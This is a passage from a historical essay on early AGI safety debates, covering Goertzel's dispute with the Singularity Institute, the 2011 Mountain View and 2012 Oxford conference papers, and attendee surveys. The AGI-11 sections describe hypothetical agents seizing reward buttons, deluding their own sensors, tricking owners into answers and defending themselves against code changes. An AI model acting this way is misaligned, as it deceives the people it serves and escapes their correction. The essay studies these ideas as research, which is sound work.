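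Wang's position is in one way more worrying than Goertzel's, because if designers cannot control what an AGI will come to want, its safety depends on an upbringing that nobody yet knows how to provide. A reader made this point in the comments on the dialogue, arguing that people are terrible at educating children, so Wang had given a reason to doubt safety research but no reason to keep making AI more capable. Another reader answered that most children grow up to be average people, not James Bond villains. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with far more power than any human has.

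Wang also explained why so few of his colleagues had answered Yudkowsky, though they had been meeting him at events for six years. He said the AGI community had ignored Friendly AI "because people have not bothered to criticize it". If Wang was right, his colleagues' silence did not mean that they agreed with Yudkowsky or were even much interested in his ideas.

### Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil

Goertzel supported his case by writing that most knowledgeable futurists who had come into close contact with the Institute's views also rejected the Scary Idea. He named Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil but quoted none of them. Three days later, a LessWrong member repeated all three names in *What I would like the SIAI to publish* and added the novelist Greg Egan.

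He was right about Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about fast takeoffs in a long series of blog posts in 2008. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a response to the essay, Hanson wrote that he was "pretty skeptical" that an unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. Even if one could, he thought its creators had only a remote chance of restraining it with a provably friendly design. He saw little point in trying to coordinate against such an outcome any time soon. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he still thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk.

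The claim about Bostrom is much weaker. When LessWrong readers asked for a reference, the best anyone offered was an older paper in which he urged caution. Dai (2010) mentioned in *everything-list and the Singularity* that Bostrom had been on the Institute's advisory board for some time, but so was Goertzel, so this proves little. At the first Summit, Bostrom had put the total risk of existential disaster at 25%. That figure allowed for the chance that people would make AGI safe or never build it, so although it seems low for someone who believed the Scary Idea, it doesn't show what he thought would happen if they built AGI carelessly.

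By 2015 Goertzel described Bostrom quite differently. He wrote that Bostrom's book presented the Scary Idea "more rigorously and soberly" than anyone at the Institute had, and that Bostrom thought superintelligence very likely to end terribly unless its makers met very particular conditions. He also complained that Bostrom never said outright that disaster was probable and left the reader to infer it. Bostrom may have changed his mind after 2010, or Goertzel may have misjudged him at the time, but in either case Bostrom's views are weak support for Goertzel's position.

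The claim is easier to believe about Kurzweil, because by 2006 he already expected AI to merge with people so closely that it would share their values. He would probably have had little reason to accept the Scary Idea, but this is an inference from his general outlook.

### The missing paper

Goertzel's complaint that nobody had clearly written out the argument was more damaging to the strong risk claim than his answers to its premises. He wanted a step-by-step argument from the premises to the conclusion that disaster was highly likely. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft chapter, which Goertzel had commented on, contained most of the ingredients but not the full argument. When he asked for one, people told him to read LessWrong until he could see that the case was implicit there.

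After the essay, Michael Anissimov, a member of the Institute's staff, promised to write a systematic argument, but he had not done so by March 2012. Goertzel said he would be satisfied with a non-mathematical argument as careful as "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", which David Chalmers had developed from his 2009 Summit talk. He suspected that anyone who tried to write such an argument would find huge holes in it, and that the Institute might already know this. He asked the Institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition.

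On 11 March 2012, Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea, at least to his satisfaction, although it was a common view at the Institute. He promised to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them. He wished Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written a paper like Chalmers's ten years earlier, and feared that without Chalmers everybody would still be waiting for one.

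He and Salamon had made a start with "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that an intelligence explosion might well follow, and that an uncontrolled one *could* destroy everything people value. Goertzel agreed with nearly all of it and found it unexciting. He called it "plain vanilla Singularitarianism" and said people from the Institute made far more extreme claims to him in conversation.

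Some of the Institute's supporters were baffled by the complaint. One reader of the dialogue thought the argument was simple enough to give in a comment: a hard takeoff makes an AI enormously powerful, its goals then become fixed, and the results are horrible unless those goals include everything people care about. The comment is clear, but it offers little evidence for any of these steps, all of which Goertzel had disputed.

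The gap reflects how the Institute had made its case. A Summit talk could leave a mixed audience with a vivid conclusion, and the blog posts could persuade people willing to read hundreds of them, but a sceptical researcher needed a single document to check. Karnofsky had also asked the Institute for better arguments, although he was judging it as a charity and had no AGI project to defend. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. The Institute had not yet given him such an argument, and it is hard to know whether he would have stopped if it had.

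### Goertzel's later views

In his 2015 essay, Goertzel assessed six claims that he attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He tended to agree that superintelligence was possible, that self-improving machines were a likely route to it, and that people would find its behaviour very hard to predict. He also tended to agree that an AGI which started with human-friendly goals and could freely modify itself would probably end up with different ones, although five years earlier he had been much more confident that a roughly human value system would last. He partly accepted that the new goals would have little in common with human values, but did not think this would probably end the human race. A very advanced AGI might, for instance, go somewhere else and leave people alone.

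In 2025 Goertzel responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He wrote that his conclusions were largely the same as in 2010, and that the leap from "might" to "almost certainly" was still the main mistake. He now also cited language models, whose behavior could be influenced by training, as a hint that machines could learn values, and he argued that certain kinds of mind naturally develop certain kinds of values. The effect of training is encouraging evidence about today's models, but it does not settle whether that effect would last in a system that could rewrite itself. He also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader corrected him in the comments, saying that their claim was about superintelligence built with anything like current technology.

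His remedy had become more political. He wanted many people to develop and govern AGI openly, and feared that alarm about extinction would hand control to a small elite or drive the work underground. He had an interest in open development, since he leads SingularityNET, a company that builds decentralised AI platforms. He still runs the AGI conferences. Eagleman, who interviewed him for a podcast in 2026, advertised the July meeting in San Francisco that year as the nineteenth.

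The podcaster Liron Shapira debated Goertzel the same year and published the transcript as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Goertzel expected human-level AGI in about 2029 and a huge increase in its abilities within another six to 12 months. In 2010 he had declined to put odds on a hard takeoff. On the new forecast, researchers would have little time to study human-level systems before they became superhuman, although they could still learn from weaker ones. He considered this transition the most dangerous period, especially if rival governments were racing each other. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he said nobody could estimate it rationally and offered "π percent".

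Goertzel still compared making AI safe to raising children, and said his three adult children had turned out to be pretty nice people. Shapira objected that much of their compassion might have been inborn. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion was inborn, and said an AGI would likewise need the right architecture, with compassion among its top goals from the start. He had worked out a mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with a suitable design would probably stay compassionate as it improved itself. He had tried and failed to convince himself that a nasty one would become kind. On this point he is closer to the Institute than his 2010 essay suggests, because he too thinks a great deal depends on how the builders design the first system.

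When Shapira asked what he would do with a dial that could speed up or slow down everyone's AI research, Goertzel said he would speed it up, because he thought his own team would reach AGI first.

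## Mountain View, August 2011: safety papers at Google

Ten months after Goertzel complained that nobody had properly written out the case for the Scary Idea, his conference series published several refereed papers on how to make advanced AI safe. The fourth AGI conference, AGI-11, ran from 3 to 6 August 2011 at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. More than 200 people came, more than to any earlier AGI conference.

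Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011), who edited the proceedings, report that the conference accepted 28 of 103 submissions as full papers and 26 as short papers, or 52% in all. The Memphis organisers had accepted 74%, so a place in the proceedings was now somewhat harder to get. The programme committee included Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, but no committee member listed the Singularity Institute as an affiliation.

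The 2010 conference in Lugano had little comparable work. Waser published a paper there on designing a safe motivational system for machines, and Hibbard later listed Waser's work from that year among recent contributions to the ethical design of AI. Hibbard remarked that much of this literature was "closely reasoned but not mathematical". In Mountain View, two sets of authors used some mathematics, and both worried about the same popular way of building a learning machine.

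### Dewey on rewards and values

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey, an associate of the Singularity Institute, started from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that the future after such an event would depend on the goals of the resulting machines, so he asked what goals the usual designs would have.

He looked first at reinforcement learners. A reinforcement learner takes an action and receives an observation and a number, the reward. Nobody tells it what the task is. It learns from experience which actions lead to high rewards, and chooses the one with the highest expected total:

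Value of an action = Σ (probability of a future, given the action) × (sum of the rewards in that future)

The builders try to hand out rewards so that the total is highest when the machine does what they want. This works only while they control the rewards. Suppose the owner of a household robot presses a button each day to give it a reward between 0 and 1. If the robot tidies the house as intended, it earns 0.8 a day on average, or 800 over the next 1,000 days. If it tries to seize the button, it has a 90% chance of earning 1 every day and a 10% chance of earning nothing, so it can expect 900. The robot therefore tries to seize the button. It has understood its task correctly, since its only goal was always to collect reward. Dewey concluded that AGIs of this kind would "often work at cross-purposes to us".

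A clumsier robot with only a 70% chance of seizing the button would expect 700 from trying, so it would carry on tidying. Its owner could easily think it valued tidiness for its own sake, and would discover the mistake after an upgrade made seizing the button the better option.

One remedy is to give the machine a utility function that refers to the state of the house, so that a captured button is worth nothing. But then the builders have to write the right function before they switch the machine on. Dewey suggested a third design, the value learner, which starts with many candidate utility functions and treats the question of which one is right as something to find out. With the notation simplified, its rule is:

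Value of an action = Σₕ P₁(h | action) × Σᵤ P₂(U | h) × U(h)

Here *h* is a complete possible history of what the machine does and observes, and P₁ is the probability of that history if the machine takes the action. *U* is one of the candidate utility functions, and P₂ is the probability that it is the right one, given *h*. The machine scores each history with all the candidates and weights each candidate's score by how likely that candidate is to be right.

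Suppose the household robot finds papers all over a desk. It assigns an 80% probability to the owner wanting a clear desk and a 20% probability to the owner needing the papers. It can also ask, which lowers utility by 1 because it interrupts the owner, and then act on the answer.

| Action | Utility if the owner wants a clear desk (80%) | Utility if the owner needs the papers (20%) | Expected utility |
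|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the papers away | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Leave them | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Ask, then act | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With these numbers, the robot asks. It would act without asking only if it were more than about 97% sure that the owner wanted a clear desk, or more than 90% sure that the owner needed the papers. The robot has no built-in rule to ask. Asking scores well because P₂ depends on the history, and once the history contains the owner's answer, the robot can work out which utility function to use.

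The weak point is P₂. Dewey's design works for any unknown utility function as long as the builders can specify what counts as evidence about it, which is a lot to require. Suppose they carelessly write a rule that treats the owner's answer as conclusive however the robot obtained it, and suppose that keeping papers for an owner who needs them is worth 4 instead of 10. An honest question then has an expected value of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. Tricking the owner into saying "clear the desk" scores 9, so the robot would choose the trick if it could. Under a better rule, an answer obtained by trickery would not count as new evidence, and the trick would be worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 21 = 3.

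Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, later worked out when agents that learn their values have a reason to interfere with the learning, and described an "indifferent" agent that has none. *Value learners & wireheading* argues for Dewey's design because a value learner's opinion of its goal changes through an abstract calculation, which it cannot rewire as it might rewire a reward button. This is true of the formula, but less obviously true of a physical machine, which has to store P₂ somewhere.

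The formula also requires a sum over every possible future and every candidate, which no real computer could carry out. Dewey had built on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, so he had defined a kind of agent without showing how to make one.

In April 2011, Tyler (2011) posted the abstract of Dewey's draft to an online discussion group, where Curt Welch responded with hostility, asking how anyone could write a whole paper about reinforcement learning machines without mentioning "reinforcement learning" or citing the field. The published abstract does use the term. It also makes a stronger claim than the draft, which concluded only that value learners were "in some ways less demanding" to design than the alternatives. Dewey's term remained in use, and LessWrong's *Value learning* traces the idea to his paper and notes that Bostrom discussed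 it at length in *Superintelligence*.

### Ring and Orseau's self-deluding agents

Mark Ring, of the IDSIA research institute in Lugano, and Laurent Orseau, of AgroParisTech in Paris, both outside the Singularity Institute, reached a similar conclusion about rewards. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they imagined giving an ideal agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it change its observations before it receives them. The box represents any shortcut a real machine might take by tampering with its sensors or its reward.

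They considered four agents. One seeks reward, one tries to reach a fixed goal, one tries to predict its observations, and one tries to learn as much as it can about the world. The first three all use the box. The reward-seeker sets its reward to the maximum of 1. If it averages 0.8 without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is about 83% sure that the box exists. If it averages 0.5, it will do so by the time it is 67% sure. The predictor feeds itself something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeker mostly avoids the box, because it can't learn anything from made-up observations. That does not make it safe for people, since its utility function gives it no reason to spare them.

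The goal-seeker's behaviour is awkward for Omohundro's claim in Memphis that a chess machine would not cheat if its goal was to win actual games. Ring and Orseau defined their agent's goal in terms of its observations, and the agent faked those observations. Hibbard tried to fix this by defining goals in terms of the agent's model of the world, an approach that *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends. Such an agent needs an accurate model, but so does anyone, because misjudging the world can create more urgent dangers than self-delusion.

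Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent that cares only about surviving. Once it can give itself the maximum reward, only a change to its code can lower its score. They compared it to a drug user, except that it keeps its ability to reason. A deluded machine might therefore be very good at defending itself.

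In a companion paper, they asked whether such agents would accept what they called the Simpleton Gambit. In the gambit, a scientist you trust completely offers an operation that will make you forever happy, all-knowing or immortal, but will leave you as intelligent as a stone. The question tests whether an agent that can rewrite its own code would ruin itself to raise its score.

Both papers use informal "arguments" where full proofs would have needed more space. The basic worry was not new. *Delusion Box* notes that Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would take control of its own reward. But Ring and Orseau reached it while studying the theory of intelligence, and were not promoting a cause.

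### Yudkowsky on what simple goals leave out

A value learner is worth building only if people cannot simply write their values down. Yudkowsky defended this assumption in a paper that the conference accepted as "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures" and printed in a much shorter form. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) begins with two common reactions to the problem of making a powerful AI turn out well. Some people propose a simple design that they think is enough, and others reply that constraining our creations is wrong or unnecessary. Yudkowsky thought the problem had a solution, but not a simple one.

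His argument starts from a mistake that beginning programmers sometimes make, which is to write code as if the computer would understand what they meant. A person told to "make people happy" understands much that the speaker left unsaid, such as that drugging everybody does not count, but a machine does only what it is programmed to do.

Yudkowsky's standard example was still the tiny smiley faces that he thought Hibbard's happiness-seeking machines might make. *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's reply that a superintelligence could recognise human expressions better than any person, and so "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. Hibbard was right about the ability, but a machine that can tell two things apart may still have a goal that treats them alike. Photographs of smiling and frowning people fit both the rule "this person is happy" and the rule "this shape curves upwards".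 The difference between the rules appears only once the machine can make things that nobody photographed.

He thought a better choice of simple goal would not help much, because people care about too many things. He cited the philosopher William Frankena, whose list of things worth having for their own sake includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. *Complexity of value* argues that these do not seem to reduce to one another, and that no one could encode the list in a single page of computer code. It concedes that nobody can establish this for certain without first settling what makes something valuable.

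Yudkowsky claimed that leaving out even one human value could spoil everything. He used the example of boredom, imagining a machine that has most human values but sees variety only as a way to find the best option. Given 1,000 evenings and 50 films, it watches each film once, picks the best, and then watches that one 950 times. Applied to the whole future, the same policy would produce one excellent experience repeatedly. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* calls the likely result of a badly built AGI "a dull, boring loss", which would require no malice from the machine.

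This last step is less secure than the others because it depends on how the parts of a good life combine. Suppose there are ten equally important parts, and the machine completely sacrifices one that its goal omits. If the value of a future is the sum of its parts, the future loses a tenth of its value. If it is more like a product, losing one part makes the whole future worthless. Someone could therefore accept that values are complex and still expect a machine with nearly the right ones to produce a fairly good world. Philosophers still disagree about this. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a view close to Yudkowsky's, on which only a narrow range of futures achieves most of what is possible, and many that look extremely advanced fall far short.

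Yudkowsky recommended that builders have machines learn human values in detail and then refine them, which is roughly what Dewey's value learner was meant to do. But Yudkowsky did not answer Goertzel's complaint in his paper. He defended only the premise that human values are complex and fragile, and gave no probability for a hard takeoff.

### Waser's alternative

In "Rational Universal Benevolence: Simpler, Safer, and Wiser Than 'Friendly AI'", Waser proposed a simple design and objected to constraint, so his paper fits both of the reactions Yudkowsky described.

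Waser thought that fear had led Friendly AI researchers to plan a powerful servant with no goals of its own, and he wanted a partner instead. He started from the rule that anything that has goals, and can learn and improve itself in pursuit of them, deserves moral consideration. He took his account of morality from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that its function is to restrain selfishness and make cooperative social life possible. A "universally benevolent entity", or UBE, accepts cooperation as its highest commitment and is otherwise free to have any goals. It may put its own survival first, because it must survive to cooperate. It protects other UBEs, punishes those who take advantage of them, and makes everyone who is not a UBE cover the expense of guarding against non-UBEs, which Waser called a "stupidity tax".

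A UBE differs technically in that it need not maximise anything for humanity. Cooperation is either a limit on its behaviour or a goal that it only has to meet well enough. This is an advantage, because the disasters in Yudkowsky's examples come from machines that push one quantity as far as it will go. A machine with a limit on its behaviour and no quantity to maximise would have less reason to act that way.

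Waser also found weaknesses in Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for deriving human values, and compared the plan to climbing without a rope. People's wishes might not converge. Yudkowsky had admitted that if only 20% of people cared about being nice, the other 80% might vote to disenfranchise them. A machine short of computing power might also act on a poor first guess about what people want.

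Waser's own plan is harder to defend when the machine is much stronger than people. Fox and Shulman had asked in 2010 why such a machine would bother to cooperate. Waser answered that no entity can be sure that a more powerful one, perhaps its own offspring, won't someday punish it for abusing its power. People's safety would then depend on the machine's estimate of a danger that nobody has ever observed. If the machine would gain 100 by taking what people own and lose 5,000 if punished, a 3% chance of punishment would mean an expected loss of 150, and it would leave people alone. At a 1% chance, the expected loss would be only 50, and it would take everything.

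He also wrote that conflict wastes resources even between parties as unequal as humans and rainforests. The example weakens his argument, because people have profited from clearing large areas of rainforest.

His confidence rested mostly on the idea that machines would accept cooperation willingly. Yet he conceded that an AI with one fixed final goal would be "mono-maniacally dangerous", and that people would be right to worry if someone were clever enough to build it and unwise enough to want it. He wrote that cooperation could easily become part of an AI's nature "if we decide to make it so". But programming it in raises Yudkowsky's problem again, because someone would have to define "selfish", "consent" and "harm to the community" precisely enough for a machine that thinks faster than its makers.

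Equality between all UBEs raises a further difficulty because a program can copy itself. Waser would let the community forbid an act when the vast majority agree that it endangers cooperation. If one benevolent machine made 70 billion copies of itself, the world's seven billion people in 2011 would have been about 9% of the community, a smaller minority than the one he accused Yudkowsky of abandoning.

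### Posters, talks and prizes

The conference gave these papers very different amounts of attention.

| Paper | Pages | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Ring, "Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents" | 10 | Talk, Saturday morning |
| Ring and Orseau, "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" | 10 | Talk, Saturday morning |
| Waser, "Rational Universal Benevolence" | 10 | Workshop talk, Thursday afternoon |
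| Dewey, "Learning What to Value" | 6 | Poster, Friday evening |
| Yudkowsky, "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI" | 6 | Poster, Friday evening |

Dewey's and Yudkowsky's posters shared a 90-minute session with 20 others, according to AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011). The programme committee chose between a talk and a poster based partly on the reviewers' opinion of a paper's quality and partly on how far it addressed "a topic of core interest to the AGI community" (AGI-11 call for papers). A poster could mean that the reviewers thought less of the paper, or that the committee did not consider human values a core topic. Both papers, written by people from the Institute, had passed anonymous review, but people at the conference could skip them.

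The Institute's people had a better chance to speak at the Future of AGI workshop on Thursday, the day before the main sessions. Its first part dealt with the ethics of advanced AGI. Omohundro presented design principles for a safe AGI infrastructure, Anna Salamon asked whether copying human brains into software could help to build safe AGI, and Shulman proposed risk-averse preferences as a safety technique. Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee, who had no post at the Institute, spoke about reward-driven learning and "the risk of an adversarial artificial general intelligence". So three separate groups came to Mountain View with a warning about rewards. Goertzel and Pitt also presented their nine suggestions for open-source AGI. The organisers fitted an introduction and eight talks into 80 minutes, so each speaker had less than the ten minutes Omohundro was given in Memphis. A panel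 discussion of up to 40 minutes followed.

Three prizes went to papers at the conference. The two Kurzweil prizes, for the best paper and the best idea, went to work on reinforcement learning with incomplete information and on a single mechanism for memory and problem-solving. Orseau and Ring won the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for their pair of papers, which included the result that most ideal agents would delude themselves. In his report for H+ Magazine, Goertzel described the two papers as steps towards connecting abstract theory with the real world, and did not present them as a warning.

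Goertzel wrote that participants had noticed less of a "wild-eyed maverick feel" than at earlier conferences and more of a sense of "normal science". He credited the location at Google and the timing. Two larger AI conferences met nearby just before and just after, and some academics who would not normally have attended came to AGI as well. Many people from Silicon Valley software companies and the local futurist community also came. As the founder of the series, Goertzel had an interest in reporting that it was becoming respectable, but he also admitted that nobody had presented a dramatic breakthrough.

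Peter Norvig, Google's head of research and the co-author of the leading AI textbook, gave brief opening remarks after the Thursday banquet. By Goertzel's account, he announced no AGI project and made it clear that AGI was not the focus of his own research, but he saw much of Google's work as part of a larger effort ultimately building towards advanced AGI. Goertzel does not mention Norvig saying anything about danger.

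The move towards normal science brought in more mainstream researchers, who could cite a safety argument in a refereed volume more easily than one in a blog post. But they had come for the technical programme, where the closest things to a warning were two 12-minute talks on idealised agents.

### The survey of attendees

After the conference, Goertzel and James Barrat, a documentary film-maker who later wrote a book about the dangers of AI, emailed the participants two questions. *AGI-11 survey* (Mills 2018) reports that 60 people replied, out of more than 200 registrations. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, and nearly 90% before 2100. About 85% agreed that AGI would be "a net positive event for humankind".

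That is roughly 51 people who said yes and nine who said no. At least 140 others did not answer. If all of them had disagreed, only about a quarter of the conference would have thought AGI beneficial, and if all had agreed, the figure would have been above 95%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the replies alone are not enough to determine the true figure, because either enthusiasts or worried people may have been more likely to answer.

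The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its response rate. Participants could answer only "true" or "false", and the question left the definition of AGI to each of them ("however I define it"). Someone who thought there was an 80% chance of a wonderful future and a 20% chance of extinction could reasonably have chosen "true". So could a firm supporter of the Singularity Institute who expected its research to succeed. Many participants who left comments complained about the survey's structure, and some wanted more or different options.

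A poll from the same year suggests that the true-or-false question left out much of what people thought. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 responses at a meeting on machine intelligence in Oxford that January, about 41% of those present. Participants could spread their probabilities over several outcomes, and they often gave a substantial chance to both a very good result and a very bad one. Most people who answered this way would count as optimists on a true-or-false question.

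Measuring the effect of the safety case would also require an earlier answer to the same question, and none exists. The nearest comparison is Arlington, where 19% had put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% for every developer. In Mountain View, 15% did not expect AGI to be good for humankind. With so few replies, the true share there could be anywhere from about 8% to 26%, and the two questions differed, so pessimism could have risen slightly, fallen slightly or stayed the same.

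Five years after the first Summit, and days after the Institute's researchers had made their case in person at a workshop, most of the attendees who answered Barrat and Goertzel still expected AGI to do more good than harm. Barrat and Goertzel did not ask how careful AGI's builders would have to be, a question Yudkowsky, Dewey and Waser had all written about.

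## Oxford, December 2012: a risk conference attached to the AGI conference

AGI-12 took place at St Anne's College, Oxford, from 8 to 11 December 2012, sixteen months after the Mountain View conference. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute hosted it and also organised an attached conference on the "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI-Impacts) on 10 and 11 December.

Vincent Müller, a philosopher at the institute, ran the academic side of AGI-Impacts with Bostrom. In his editorial to the papers, *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), Müller put attendance at AGI-12 at about 150 and wrote that "the vast majority" also came to AGI-Impacts. PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* lists the risk sessions on the Monday and Tuesday afternoons, after AGI-12's tutorials on Monday morning and its sessions on neuroscience and a research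 roadmap on Tuesday morning. Anyone registered for AGI-12 could attend AGI-Impacts free. Because attending was so easy, the high attendance shows that AGI researchers were willing to listen, but not that they went out of their way to.

They would also have heard the subject discussed at AGI-12 itself. Bostrom gave an hour-long keynote there, "The Superintelligence Control Problem", just before the first session of technical papers. By comparison, Omohundro had been given ten minutes in a workshop in Memphis. Bill Hibbard presented two papers on safe AI design in one of Sunday's main sessions.

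### An invitation from the AGI side

Müller thanked the AGI community for its "openness to these issues of security", citing the high attendance and the fact that the community "initiated this connection". As host he had reason to be polite, but his claim was specific. It was also surprising, because Goertzel had rejected the Scary Idea two years earlier, and Pei Wang had said as recently as that April that the AGI community ignored Friendly AI.

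Müller did not say who made the approach, or why. Whoever did may have thought the danger was real and wanted a conference about it, or thought outsiders exaggerated it and wanted a chance to answer them. Researchers in a young field with few university posts may also simply have liked the idea of meeting in Oxford. The invitation is good evidence that the AGI organisers did not regard the risk argument as an embarrassment or an attack, but we can infer little from it about how many of them accepted the argument.

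The organisers called for papers on how to predict the effects of superintelligent machines, how to keep advanced AI safe and predictable, and how to be rigorous in a field without experiments. They received 39 submissions and accepted 11 (28%) after double-blind review. This was a much lower rate than the 52% accepted in Mountain View, although the organisers had asked only for abstracts of 400 to 800 words. Most submissions were about risks, so Müller dropped "impacts" from the title when he published a selection.

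### The keynotes

Bruce Schneier, a computer-security expert, spoke about his new book *Liars and Outliers*. He argued that security depends on building and keeping trust, and that many people, including agents of the state, undermine it. The talk was about human societies and did not appear in the published volume.

Omohundro gave the other keynote. He reused his example of the chess machine, now saying it would be led to "breaking into computers and robbing banks". Four years earlier he had mostly described the problem, but now he proposed a remedy, the "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy". Engineers would first build limited systems that they could mathematically prove safe, then use those to help build more powerful ones. Goertzel had already objected to this kind of plan, arguing that a proof is only as good as its definition of "safe". Building in stages leaves that difficulty in place, but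 it lets engineers start with narrow definitions, such as "never uses more than this much power", which are far easier to write than a definition of human good.

The published volume also included the critique of his drives by Armstrong and colleagues.

### Goertzel's GOLEM

Goertzel's paper described the goal-preserving design he had mentioned in his quarrel with the Singularity Institute. He called it the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture, or GOLEM, and argued that it might let a machine radically improve its intelligence while keeping its original goals.

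An operating program chooses the machine's actions. A second component searches for better programs, and a third predicts what the world would be like if each of them replaced the operating program. A goal evaluator then scores the predicted worlds by how well they meet the original goal. Suppose the current program scores 0.70. A cleverer one that keeps the goal scores 0.85, and the cleverest, which would abandon the goal and collect stamps, scores 0.10. The machine installs the one that scores 0.85. It may replace most of its parts this way, but the evaluator and the rules for making replacements stay fixed.

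This turns Omohundro's prediction that machines would guard their goals into a deliberate safety feature. It would protect a bad goal just as effectively, so the builders still have to choose a good one before they start. The scores also depend on how accurate the predictions are. If each upgrade carried an independent 1% chance of a serious misjudgment, the chance of getting through 100 upgrades without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

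Goertzel's argument was informal, and he claimed only that GOLEM "may be capable" of preserving its goals. Although he had told the Institute that its fears were overblown, he has kept working on goal preservation, one of its central problems. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel 2024) allows for goals that change within limits as well as goals that stay fixed.

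### Brundage on machine ethics

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Miles Brundage (2014) argued that giving machines ethical principles or judgment, an approach known as machine ethics, could not guarantee that they would behave well. His reasons were the nature of ethics, the limits of computers and the complexity of the world. He accepted that the approach might make good behaviour more likely in some situations.

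The first of these is the hardest to solve by engineering. People have argued about ethics for thousands of years without settling on one theory, and the principles they do share conflict in particular cases, as when telling the truth would get somebody killed. Computing limits matter because a rule such as "choose the action with the best results" is useless to a machine that cannot work out the results. Even 40 yes-or-no decisions in a row allow about 1.1 trillion different courses of action.

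Brundage added that even a complete technical solution would not ensure a good outcome for society, because a builder could, for example, leave the ethics out.

A delivery robot that behaves well 99.9% of the time might be acceptable, because people can repair the damage and correct the robot. The Singularity Institute worried about a machine that nobody could correct, for which a single failure might be irreversible. Brundage's conclusion therefore weighs against trying to make such a machine safe with a list of principles.

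### Kornai's theorem

András Kornai, a Hungarian mathematician and linguist, wanted the guarantee that Brundage thought impossible. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) pointed out that no machine, however intelligent, can square the circle with ruler and compass, because mathematicians have proved that it can't be done. He hoped to bind machines to a moral principle in the same way.

He looked to mathematics because he thought nothing else was reliable enough. He estimated that safety from extinction required no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, while even the best measurements in physics are accurate to only about 12 digits. Mathematicians make mistakes too, so he wanted a short argument that a computer could check.

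His candidate came from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who had tried in 1978 to derive morality from the mere fact of acting for a purpose. Much simplified, the argument runs:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, by my own standards.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
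5. I must therefore claim a right to them.
6. Whatever gives me that right as an agent gives it to every other agent, so I must respect theirs.

On this view, an AGI that harmed people would be contradicting itself. Kornai noticed that the argument's early steps are close to Omohundro's, and he treated freedom and well-being as a subset of the basic drives. Omohundro inferred from a machine's needs that it would take what it wanted, whereas Gewirth inferred that it would have to respect the needs of others.

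The main problem is step 5. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi needs electricity, and may fight to keep it without believing that anyone who cuts the power has violated its rights. If it never claims any rights for itself, it has none to extend to others. Gewirth had replies to this objection, and philosophers have argued over them for decades. Kornai quoted one critic, Kai Nielsen, who thought the conclusion "just has to be wrong" and that the only task was to find the mistake.

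Kornai wrote that AGIs would have to behave morally *provided* someone could formally show Gewirth's argument to be conclusive. In his editorial, Müller leaves out this condition and says that the argument "shows" how a sufficiently rational agent will come to understand what is moral.

Kornai saw problems even with a proof. A machine might not recognise people as agents, much as people do not worry about the rights of goldfish. It might also understand the argument and ignore it, since people live with contradictions all the time. He answered that more intelligent machines would accept the principle and restrain the others, as he thought competent people tend to restrain the wicked. He hoped for a further theorem showing that moral machines would have an evolutionary advantage, but admitted that this part was speculative.

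Others took up the proposal. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) translated Gewirth's theory into a form that a proof-checking program could read and, after minor repairs, found that the conclusion followed. They called this a first step towards assessing Kornai's claim and said they were not defending Gewirth. A computer can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but this won't persuade someone who rejects a premise. *Safety without alignment* (2023) builds on the same argument and still starts with the words "If we accept". It also recommends monitoring an AGI's thoughts, as parents use a baby monitor, until the AGI can argue for its right to privacy, a sensible precaution that suggests limited confidence in the theorem.

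The other papers ranged from the moral status of software copies of animal brains to ways of stopping machines from cheating on their own goals.

### The $1,000 prize

The Singularity Institute offered $1,000 for the best paper at either conference on safe designs or goals for AGI. It named the award the Turing Prize, after Alan Turing, whose centenary fell that year. (The Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is a different thing.)

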